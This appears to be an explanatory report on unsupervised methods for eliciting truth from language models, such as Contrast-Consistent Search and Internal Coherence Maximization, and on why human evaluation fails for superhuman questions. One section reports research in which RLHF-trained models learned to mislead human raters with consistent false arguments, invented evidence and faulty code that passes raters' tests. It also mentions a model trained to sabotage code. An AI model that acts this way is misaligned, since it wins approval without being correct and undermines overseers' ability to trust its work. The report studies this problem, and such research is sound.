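# Can unsupervised truth-finding avoid the limits of human evaluation as AI models become superhuman?

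## Why does human evaluation fail for superhuman models?

Unsupervised truth-finding methods try to recover what an AI model represents as true without relying on human judgements of which answers are right. Most of this work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers usually train these models on human judgements, by having people write good answers for a model to copy or rate the answers it gives. This works only when people can tell a good answer from a bad one, which they can no longer do on some questions.

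### How people train a language model

Developers begin training a language model by having a neural network, a large system of adjustable numbers, predict the next word across a huge collection of writing. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to give the actual next word a higher probability. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but its training did not specifically favor true continuations over false ones.

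At the next stage, people write demonstrations, which are examples of good answers that the developer trains the model to reproduce. They also rate answers that the model itself produces. Developers usually use these ratings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer collects ratings on a sample of outputs and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because having people rate every answer would cost too much. Even so, Meta's Llama 2 chat models used nearly 30,000 demonstrations and 3 million preference judgements, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025).

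A human label is a person's judgement that an answer is right or wrong, or better than another. Researchers test a training method by comparing the model's answers with golden labels, the benchmark's reference answers, which they treat as correct. Golden labels often come from people too, but under better conditions. In one common test of helpfulness, for example, the golden label is the majority vote of four raters.

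### What a model computes and what it outputs

While a network processes a sentence, its layers compute long lists of numbers, the activations. Write φ(x) for the activations that a sentence x produces. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property from them, such as whether x is true. A simple probe has the form

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

where θ is a list of weights, one for each activation, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p(x) can serve as a probability. Normally a researcher fits θ and b to sentences that carry labels. The language model itself stays as it was.

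A model's activations can hold information that its answers don't reveal. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions with two possible answers each. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the test sets. The outputs of the other five were right 67.2 percent of the time, after a correction for models that favour one answer regardless of the question. Probes trained on the models' activations with labels were right 83.7 percent of the time. Part of that gap may come from what the probes learned from their labels, but it still suggests that the models had latent knowledge, which is information that a model encodes but may not report in its outputs.

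The same researchers also placed a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models stayed about as accurate, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. UnifiedQA more likely continued the pattern of wrong answers than lost knowledge, since a few false lines in a prompt presumably do not erase anything a model has learned.

### Imitation and approval

A model trained to imitate people also learns their mistakes, including common misconceptions. When a demonstration is wrong, training reinforces the wrong answer, even if the model has the information to do better.

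Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, but a reward model that learns from human ratings has no way to penalise errors the raters miss. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training will favour confidence. Burns and colleagues trace both problems to the training objective, and conclude that making models larger probably won't solve either. A more capable model is better at meeting its training objective, which in both cases is something other than the truth.

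For some years, the claim about ratings rested mostly on theory and on models that researchers had deliberately set up to mislead. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect under ordinary training. They distinguish three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the score used in training. Training raises the score, which imitates human judgement and shares its blind spots. Human approval can therefore rise too, without any gain in correctness.

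The researchers tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests. The researchers paid raters more for correct decisions and did not tell them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

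For question answering, the researchers trained with two reward models. One learned from human ratings of arguments on the same kind of task, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward agreed with human ratings almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63).

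In all three set-ups correctness barely improved. The raters' judgements changed a good deal:

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

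With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before RLHF. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's errors had changed. Before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer, or cited evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible. Its faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. Those models improved at the task and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

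The experiment also suggests that looking inside a model may not be a reliable alternative to human evaluation. One type of probe had detected faulty programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its code. The same type of probe did little better than chance on the model trained with ordinary RLHF.

The models were small by today's standards, with about 7 billion parameters each, and the raters were short of time. The golden labels came from readers who could settle the same questions without a time limit. The study therefore shows what happens when raters lack time, and applying its result to raters who lack ability is a further step. That step seems reasonable to me, since training exploits whatever raters miss, regardless of why they miss it. The practical difference is that without golden labels, nobody could have made the table above,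 and a developer would have seen only the rising approval.

<!-- Correction to the paragraph above: the sentence beginning "The step seems reasonable" should read "The step seems reasonable, since training exploits whatever raters miss, for whatever reason they miss it." -->

### Which questions are superhuman

In 2025 Wen and colleagues studied a task that human raters lacked the ability to do well: picking which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was written by a woman. Five annotators got 60 percent of the test pairs right, barely better than guessing. A model that learned from the correct labels reached about 80 percent, and one that learned from the annotators' labels did much worse. The annotators never contradicted themselves, so a consistency check would have found nothing wrong with their labels. The test was small, and researchers could score it only because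 the bloggers had stated their gender.

In this report, a superhuman question is one that a model has the information to answer but its human evaluators cannot settle. The definition applies to questions because no model is superhuman at everything. A model can be better than people at guessing who wrote a blog post and worse at many other tasks. Whether a question is superhuman also depends on who the evaluators are and what they have to work with, since a reader who can't answer a question in three minutes may answer it easily in an afternoon. If the model lacks the information, the question is not superhuman, and no training method will elicit the answer.

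People can check answers to some questions that they cannot answer themselves. OpenAI reports that one of its internal models disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry about the unit distance problem. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. People can also check programs if the tests are thorough, but the faulty programs of 2024 show that passing a few simple tests is weak evidence that a program is correct.

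Expert checking can also fail. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such attempts are hard to verify without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company came to believe that at least five attempts were likely correct, but one it had been confident in turned out to be wrong.

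### The 722 manuscripts

A much larger case followed on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed. Many come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted such proofs for 127 of the 372 solved problems at release. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42 percent of the main results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI acknowledged that results without a formal proof may contain errors.

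A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A sign error had broken a central argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI said an internal audit found the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts.

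It is hard to say how much confidence the rest deserve. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi (2026) argues that the model's checking must be fairly good, since plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake and they have found few. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs that lack a Lean version. The small number of known errors would be stronger evidence if more people could read the papers, many of which run to over 100 pages. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

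Even when a Lean proof guarantees that the formal argument holds, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, did not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

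Experts could settle many questions that can't be checked quickly, but it would take them months of work. That may be good enough for mathematicians, who have always been willing to wait, but it is of little use for training, which requires thousands of judgements.

Mathematics is the easier case, because a computer can in principle check any of these proofs once someone has translated it into Lean. No such check exists for which of two research programmes is more likely to succeed, or whether a policy will do harm in twenty years. People cannot answer these questions reliably, or verify an answer by the time the label is needed for training. A rater who has to label an answer anyway can record only how convincing it seems. Some researchers propose dropping human labels altogether for questions like these.

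## What is the argument for removing human labels?

The argument for removing human labels comes mainly from a 2022 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues, and from Burns's own longer explanation of the reasoning. He imagines a model that learns to predict news articles from their publication dates and becomes good at predicting articles that haven't been written yet. The model would then have information about the future that people lack. Its developers could train it to make only claims that raters can assess, but this would waste much of that information. If they let it make claims that raters can't assess, the problem of raters approving convincing errors would return. Burns wants a way to get the information out that doesn't depend on raters.

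His argument has roughly four premises. A feature here is any property of a text that a model represents.

1. Whether a text is true helps to predict what comes next, so a capable model will represent it.
2. Useful features tend to have a simple form in a model's activations.
3. Truth obeys logical rules that few other features obey.
4. A method that uses no labels has no built-in boundary between human-level and superhuman questions, so success on questions people can answer is evidence about questions they cannot.

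If all of this holds, researchers could search a model for a simple feature that obeys logic, check it on questions with known answers, and then rely on it for questions without them. No one needs an experiment to establish that truth obeys logical rules, or that a method without labels doesn't directly use human judgment. The rest of the argument consists of empirical claims about neural networks, any of which could be false.

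### Truth as a useful feature

A base model learns whatever helps it predict the next word. Models learn to track whether a review is positive, for example, because positive reviews usually stay positive. Burns expects the same to happen with truth. An accurate article about vaccines will probably continue accurately, and one that opens with a false claim will probably make more of them, so tracking whether a text is true helps the model predict what comes next. A model that represents the truth will still continue a false article with more falsehoods.

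*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) checked whether falsehoods cluster, using news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned was real. About 2 percent of the mentions were certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods occurred at random. This is only a rough measure of false claims, since an article can mention an event to deny that it happened.

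The researchers also calculated how much a model can gain by tracking truth. Suppose every text makes two statements, which are both correct with probability ρ and otherwise both random. If there are very many possible answers, a model that tracks whether the first statement was correct reduces its average prediction error on the second by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The gain is a full bit when half the texts are correct, but only about 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. The premise therefore works best for training text that mixes reliable and unreliable sources, as the internet does.

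When Ravfogel and colleagues trained small networks on texts of this kind, the networks first memorised the facts. More slowly, they came to represent whether a text was correct, in a form that a simple probe could detect. The "correct" answer in this experiment was the one that appeared most often in the training data. The experiment therefore shows how a network could come to track agreement with its training text, which differs from truth wherever most of that text is wrong.

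*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) hypothesizes a related mechanism, in which models group sources with shared features into "personas", some more truthful than others, and apply what they have learned about a persona to new contexts.

Usefulness alone does not guarantee that a model represents the truth of a particular sentence. Burns and colleagues point out that the model must be able to judge the sentence and must actually do so while processing it. For example, a model might be able to check a sum when a user asks, but not check one that appears in passing. They say it is unclear when both conditions hold.

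### A simple form

The second premise is that if a model represents truth, the information is unlikely to be spread across its activations in a way that is very hard to read. In the simplest case, truth is represented as a direction, meaning that a single list of weights, like θ in the probe described earlier, separates true inputs from false ones.

Burns cites examples from other areas of machine learning. Networks learn a list of numbers for each word, and subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king", then adding the list for "woman", gives roughly the list for "queen". Image networks often arrange pictures so that a linear classifier can tell the categories apart, even when trained without category labels. Burns would bet that the pattern more or less holds for the first superhuman language models too.

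Studies of truth itself have had more mixed results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found consistent truth directions in some models but not others. More capable models had stronger ones, especially where statements contained negations, which gives the argument some support. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of statements and on question answering. But according to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), earlier work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler showed that probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, because truth takes up two dimensions, not one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the direction also depends on the layer of the network, the difficulty of the task and the instructions in the prompt. It appeared in earlier layers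 for factual questions and in later ones for reasoning.

This evidence supports the weaker premise that truth often has a simple form in a particular layer, for a particular kind of question and prompt. That premise is harder to use because a researcher without labels can't easily tell which layer or prompt to choose.

If models represent truth in a simple form, that would also help methods that use labels. If one direction tracks truth, a probe trained on a few reliable labels should find it more easily than a complicated rule for predicting what raters will approve of. One could therefore object that the argument is about how simply models represent truth and has little to do with removing labels. Burns agrees that many unsupervised methods need truth to have a simple form. But his broader aim is to combine enough properties of truth that nothing else has all of them, and he doubts that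 human oversight would help much with that.

### Logic in place of labels

The property he starts with is negation. If a statement is true then its negation is false, so the probabilities of the two should add up to 1:

p(x) + p(not x) = 1

Most features fail this test. For example, "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals" are both about cats, so a feature that detects the topic gives both the same value. The rule holds whether or not anyone knows the answer, so it can constrain a search where labels are unavailable. But it requires questions with a clear answer, which excludes many questions of value or taste.

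How many other features pass the test is an empirical question that depends on what a given model represents. A particular person's beliefs, for instance, will pass if they are consistent. Burns calls such features truth-like and expects a model to represent only a few of them consistently. A model is unlikely to represent what Bill Gates would think of every sentence unless it is prompted to.

The argument still holds if there are a few such rivals. If a search found eight candidates, three bits of further information would be enough to pick one. Burns usually imagines needing one to three bits.

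### No built-in boundary

Burns wants experiments on present models to be informative about future ones, and he considers the loss of reliable human evaluation the biggest difference between the two for this purpose. Experiments with human feedback on easy questions provide little evidence about questions whose answers raters can't judge. A search that uses only activations and logic runs the same way on both kinds of question, so Burns concludes that its success on human-level questions may be meaningful evidence about superhuman ones.

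Researchers can also test the search better if they keep the golden labels out of it and use them only to score the result. Adding the labels to the search would probably improve accuracy, but a method that needed them to do well might be fitting the labels themselves, and would then be likely to fail on questions without labels.

Another approach, easy-to-hard generalization, trains a model on questions people can label and relies on what it learns carrying over to harder ones. Burns hopes unsupervised methods can avoid relying on this. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested both approaches on datasets designed to resemble difficult real cases and found that neither was reliable.

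Burns's inference depends on future models representing the answers to superhuman questions much as present models represent the answers to ordinary ones. He acknowledges that they may not, since present models might represent only what a person would say is true. People also wrote most of the text that these models learn from, so a model could still have human limits even if the method uses no human labels. A direct test needs questions that evaluators cannot answer but researchers can, like the gender of a blog post's author, which researchers knew because the bloggers had stated it.

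Critics of the method Burns and colleagues built on this argument accept part of its motive. In the talk *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, the speaker notes that as AI systems improve, it may be easier to measure how well a system performs than to know its reasons. Without labels for those reasons, either the method that extracts them or the method that checks them has to be unsupervised.

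### Two senses of "unsupervised"

Asking a base model a question and accepting its answer is unsupervised in a weak sense, because nobody collected labels for the question. Burns does not think this is enough, because a base model's answers can repeat human mistakes.

He wants methods that are unsupervised in a stronger sense, relying on neither human labels nor the model's outputs. Burns and colleagues therefore work from activations alone. They make the same complaint about some earlier methods that also used logical consistency. Those methods compared a model's answers with one another, but the model had still been trained to imitate people.

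The stronger sense rules out one way human error can enter, but not every way, because the activations come from the same network as the outputs, and that network was trained on human text.

### What the 2022 results left open

The method of 2022, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), looks for a probe that gives confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation. On average it was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own outputs. Burns regards this as evidence that researchers can sort true from false using unlabelled activations, which he had not been sure was possible at all. He is explicit about what the results do not show:

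- that future models will represent truth simply when people don't know the answer, although he predicts that they will
- that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense
- that the method can separate what a model believes from what a human would say
- that it can recover superhuman knowledge
- that it can detect lies by a model that is actively deceiving people
- that it is reliable enough for practical use

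He says researchers lacked good ways to run the test for superhuman knowledge and deception. These gaps are large, since superhuman questions were the reason for removing labels.

Burns also names three worries about applying CCS to a much more capable model. The method may be too unreliable, which concerns him least because he sees it as a prototype that can be improved a lot. He considers the other two worries more serious but probably solvable. A model might have superhuman knowledge without connecting it to sentences in human language, or CCS might find what a human would say instead of what the model represents as true.

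### Eliciting what a model has already learned

Later work shifted the emphasis from finding a truth feature to drawing out a skill. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), whose first author was also Burns, studied strong models trained on the imperfect labels of weaker ones. The paper suggests that this may work when the task is already salient to the strong model, meaning that it stands out in the model's processing. For the largest models, five worked examples in the prompt worked about as well on many tasks as further training. On this view, as *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains, the weak labels bring out the strong model's latent knowledge instead of teaching it something entirely new.

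Wen and colleagues (2025), including Burns, go a step further and ignore the weak human labels. They argue that a base model has already learned rich representations of concepts such as mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, so developers should not need to teach it much about them and can try to elicit them instead. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. Developers then train the model on those labels.

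To support the claim that base models already have the skills, Wen and colleagues cite work in which these models, given enough attempts at a problem, did at least as well as models with further training. This support is limited, because a model that labels its own data has to recognise which answer is right, and getting the right answer in one of many attempts doesn't show that it can.

The new version of the argument applies to any concept the model has learned, and it no longer requires truth to lie along a direction in the activations. But it is unsupervised only in a weaker sense, because ICM relies on the probabilities the model assigns to possible labels, and the model was trained to predict human text. ICM also fails when the concept is not salient to the model, such as one person's unusual taste in poems.

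The algorithm also doesn't remove the need for people entirely. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues for Anthropic, says that developers still need human input, such as a description of the task, because the algorithm gives them only limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

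## How can truth be sought in a model's internal states?

In Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), Burns and colleagues fit a simple probe by penalising answers that break the negation rule, instead of using labels.

### From a question to a probability

The researcher starts with questions that have exactly two possible answers, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes each one twice, ending in "Yes" in one text (x⁺) and "No" in the other (x⁻). These two texts form a contrast pair. One is true and the other false, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. If the question is about the sentiment of a film review, the endings can be "positive" and "negative".

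The researcher then runs both texts through the model and records the activations φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻), usually at the last token. These differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A search for opposites could easily pick up the wording instead of the truth. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract from each "Yes" text the average activations of all the "Yes" texts, μ⁺, and do the same for the "No" texts:

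φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Subtracting this average removes whatever all the "Yes" texts have in common. Information about truth should remain, because "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others. If "Yes" were right for every question, the subtraction would remove the information about truth too. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by using datasets in which both answers were correct equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail on unbalanced training data, and a researcher without labels cannot check whether the data are balanced.

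Next comes the probe, p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b). Its weights start at random, and training adjusts them to reduce the sum of two penalties, or losses, averaged over all pairs:

L(consistency) = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L(confidence) = [min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the confidence loss requires one of the two probabilities to be close to zero. The confidence loss is not enough alone either, because a probe could satisfy it perfectly by giving every statement a probability of zero.

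After training, p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) are both estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes". They may differ slightly, so CCS averages them:

p̃ = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

and answers "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

Suppose the probe gives a probability of 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 both times would have a total loss of 0.25. The average probability for "Yes" is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so CCS predicts "Yes".

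If the two probabilities are swapped, so that "Yes" gets 0.2 and "No" gets 0.9, both losses stay the same, but the prediction falls to 0.15 and CCS answers "No". The losses therefore don't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. CCS sorts answers into two groups, and someone still has to work out which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues used the test labels for this, but also describe a way to do it without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them must be false, so a sentence that asserts both must be false. The group that contains such sentences is the false one, provided the model can evaluate them. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used this kind of logic in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

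### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues took up to 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, completing stories and answering questions about a passage. They used about nine wordings for each dataset. They trained each probe ten times from different random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, which is computed without labels.

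The table compares the accuracy of CCS, in percent, with that of the supervised probe and the models' corrected outputs, which Burns and colleagues call calibrated zero-shot prompting. It covers the five models that count towards the averages. The top principal component and clustering are simpler alternatives to CCS that use the same contrast pairs.

| | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
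|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot prompting | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Top principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Clustering | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 70.2 |
| Supervised probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

CCS closed 4 of the 16.5 percentage points between prompting and the supervised probe, or about 24 percent of the gap. Much of this came from one model, T5, on which CCS beat prompting by 12.7 points. Without T5, the average gain would have been less than 2 points, and CCS did worse than prompting on RoBERTa. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording, with a standard deviation across wordings of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for prompting.

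The gains were largest for T5 and GPT-J, whose own answers were not much better than guessing. That fits the idea that activations contain information missing from the outputs. Burns and colleagues tested this more directly in a separate experiment, using a version of DeBERTa that had only learned to fill in missing words. They put the word "positive" or "negative" before each review instead of after it, so the model's output at the end of the text was unlikely to indicate the sentiment. Reading the answer from that output gave 71.6 percent accuracy, while CCS reached 93.7 percent on the same reviews.

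Probes also worked on tasks they had not been trained on. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. This makes it unlikely that CCS was just finding quirks of each dataset, although a direction that works on many tasks could still represent something other than truth.

The experiment with misleading prompts, described earlier, is weak evidence that UnifiedQA represented the truth internally while its outputs imitated falsehoods. Absurd answers in the prompts, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, lowered the accuracy of the model's outputs by 9.5 points, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. But Burns and colleagues found that adding correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the outputs, so the drop may have come from unfamiliar text.

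The result also depended on where the probe read the activations. CCS stayed accurate when it used UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that processes the input. When it used the decoder, which produces the answer, accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, about as much as it did with prompting, so most of the benefit was lost. Burns and colleagues could choose the encoder without labels because it generally gave a lower loss.

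### Contrast pairs do most of the work

The consistency loss contains the logic that motivated CCS, but it does not seem to explain these results. The two simpler methods in the table use neither of the CCS losses, yet both came within about a point of CCS on average. Both start from the difference between the two halves of each pair, φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻). One uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most, then classifies each pair by which side of zero its difference falls on along that direction. The other looks for a direction along which the differences form two clusters.

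In *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search (CCS)* (2023), Scott Emmons calculated that the simpler methods reach 97 and 98 percent of CCS's accuracy, and concluded that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's performance. These percentages slightly overstate how close the methods are, since guessing alone would reach about 70 percent of CCS's accuracy. PCA improved on prompting by 2.9 points and CCS by 4.0, so the special losses might account for about a quarter of CCS's gain. Emmons suspects that even this difference may arise because the CCS probe has an adjustable constant, b, while the simpler methods use a fixed threshold of zero.

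Other models gave similar results. In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and found that PCA and another standard clustering method generally did at least as well as CCS on ordinary prompts. CCS and PCA also agreed more often than independent methods with their accuracies would. The researchers took this as evidence that CCS doesn't exploit the special structure of truth.

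However, PCA on contrast pairs isn't as free of logic as it looks. Let X and Y be the values of the "Yes" and "No" halves along some direction. Both average zero after the subtraction step, so the variance that PCA maximises is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the values lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term raises the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Emmons credits this derivation to Nora Belrose. It shows that PCA rewards roughly what the CCS losses reward, so its success doesn't prove that consistency is irrelevant. The researcher has already put negation into the data by writing out both answers, and most standard methods can take advantage of that.

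Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes with only one of the two losses at a time. They used Llama-2-7b and five datasets on which CCS was between 87 and 100 percent accurate. Accuracy was still 81 to 100 percent with the confidence loss alone, but only 60 to 70 percent with the consistency loss alone. Preventing the trivial answer of 0.5 in other ways did not help, so the confidence loss must do more than rule out that answer.

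They explain that a direction can be consistent just because activations hardly vary along it. Every statement then gets a probability close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about 1 whatever the direction represents. The confidence loss steers the probe towards directions along which activations vary a lot. This usually helps, because the two statements in a well-made contrast pair differ mainly in truth, which makes truth one of the largest sources of variation.

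The direction that tracks truth is not always the largest source of variation. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer, PCA fell to between 51 and 56 percent on three datasets where CCS scored over 90 percent. The direction was still there, but only as the second or fourth largest source of variation. Good contrast pairs were not enough in these cases, and the CCS losses made a large difference.

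Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to how much the activations vary. Along a good direction, the two halves of a pair are each large but nearly cancel when added. Standard linear algebra can find such directions exactly, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. It also ranks all the candidates, so a researcher can see whether one direction stands out or several score about equally well.

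The ranking helped explain why CCS did poorly on COPA, a dataset that asks which of two events is more likely to be the cause or effect of another. The top direction tracked whether an answer was pleasant or unpleasant, separating "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious", for example. The second direction picked the right answer 70 percent of the time, slightly better than the best CCS probe. But Schouten and Bloem worked out what the top direction represented by reading examples, which would be harder if people did not understand the questions.

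### Removing distractions

An unsupervised probe can pick up features such as sentiment instead of truth because they stand out more. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such features before training the probe. They first averaged the activations of the two halves of each pair. Since one half is true and the other false, the average should contain little information about which is which, but it keeps whatever the halves share, such as an irrelevant word in the prompt. They then used an algorithm to group pairs with similar averages, and normalised the activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts separately within each group, much as CCS does for the whole dataset.

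Laurito and colleagues suggest that a feature shared by both halves doesn't cancel out as expected when a method compares them, because models also represent combinations of features. If a prompt ends in "positive" and then "banana", the model may represent the two words together, and that combination differs between the halves.

They tested the method on Mistral-7B. In one experiment they added one random word to half of a set of film reviews and a different word to the rest. In another they inserted a fictional character's opinion of the review, which they had chosen at random. They also checked whether accuracy on a set of true and false claims depended on introducing a careful "Professor Smith" in the prompt. The figures are average accuracies in percent:

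| | CCS | CCS with Cluster-Norm | PCA | PCA with Cluster-Norm | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Character's opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Claims, plain prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| Claims, professor prompt | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

Cluster-Norm recovered much of the accuracy that CCS lost to distractions, but it barely helped PCA when the distraction was the character's opinion. It made almost no difference on the claims, where accuracy was still about 10 points or more higher with the professor. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method removes distracting features but cannot separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

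*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, by Fry, Fallows and colleagues, proposes a different loss for training the probe, with a setting that controls the balance between the loss's goals. One value of this setting produces nearly the same probe as CCS. A better value seems to produce a somewhat more accurate one, though the paper describes this result as tentative.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

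In recent tests, the accuracy of CCS varied widely by task. When Schouten and Bloem applied it to the activations at the answer itself, it was at least 99 percent accurate on simple statements about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers. It averaged 71 percent on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but single runs ranged from 49 to 90 percent depending only on the random starting point. On RTE, a similar test, it averaged 54 percent. The datasets with unreliable results were also the ones with several competing directions.

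In 2026 Canavan and colleagues found that highly salient features other than truth impaired all the probing and prompting methods they studied. Unbalanced data impaired some of them, and the methods were often overconfident on questions about values, which may have no correct answer. Combining several predictors made the methods more robust to some distractions but did not solve the problem. The researchers noticed these failures because they had labels to compare with, and they point out that failures could go unnoticed in real use.

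Wen and colleagues compared CCS with ICM in 2025. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, CCS reached 67.0 percent accuracy and ICM reached 77.0. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the figures were 63.0 and 90.9 percent. On Alpaca, where the task is to pick the more helpful of two answers, CCS reached 53.0 percent, close to chance, and ICM reached 68.0. The CCS figures are its best results across all layers of the network, which gave it an advantage because picking the best layer requires labels. ICM, which uses the model's output probabilities, was still considerably more accurate on these tasks. The activations may nevertheless have contained the answers, because CCS uses a linear probe, which may have missed them.

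## How can a model label its own training data?

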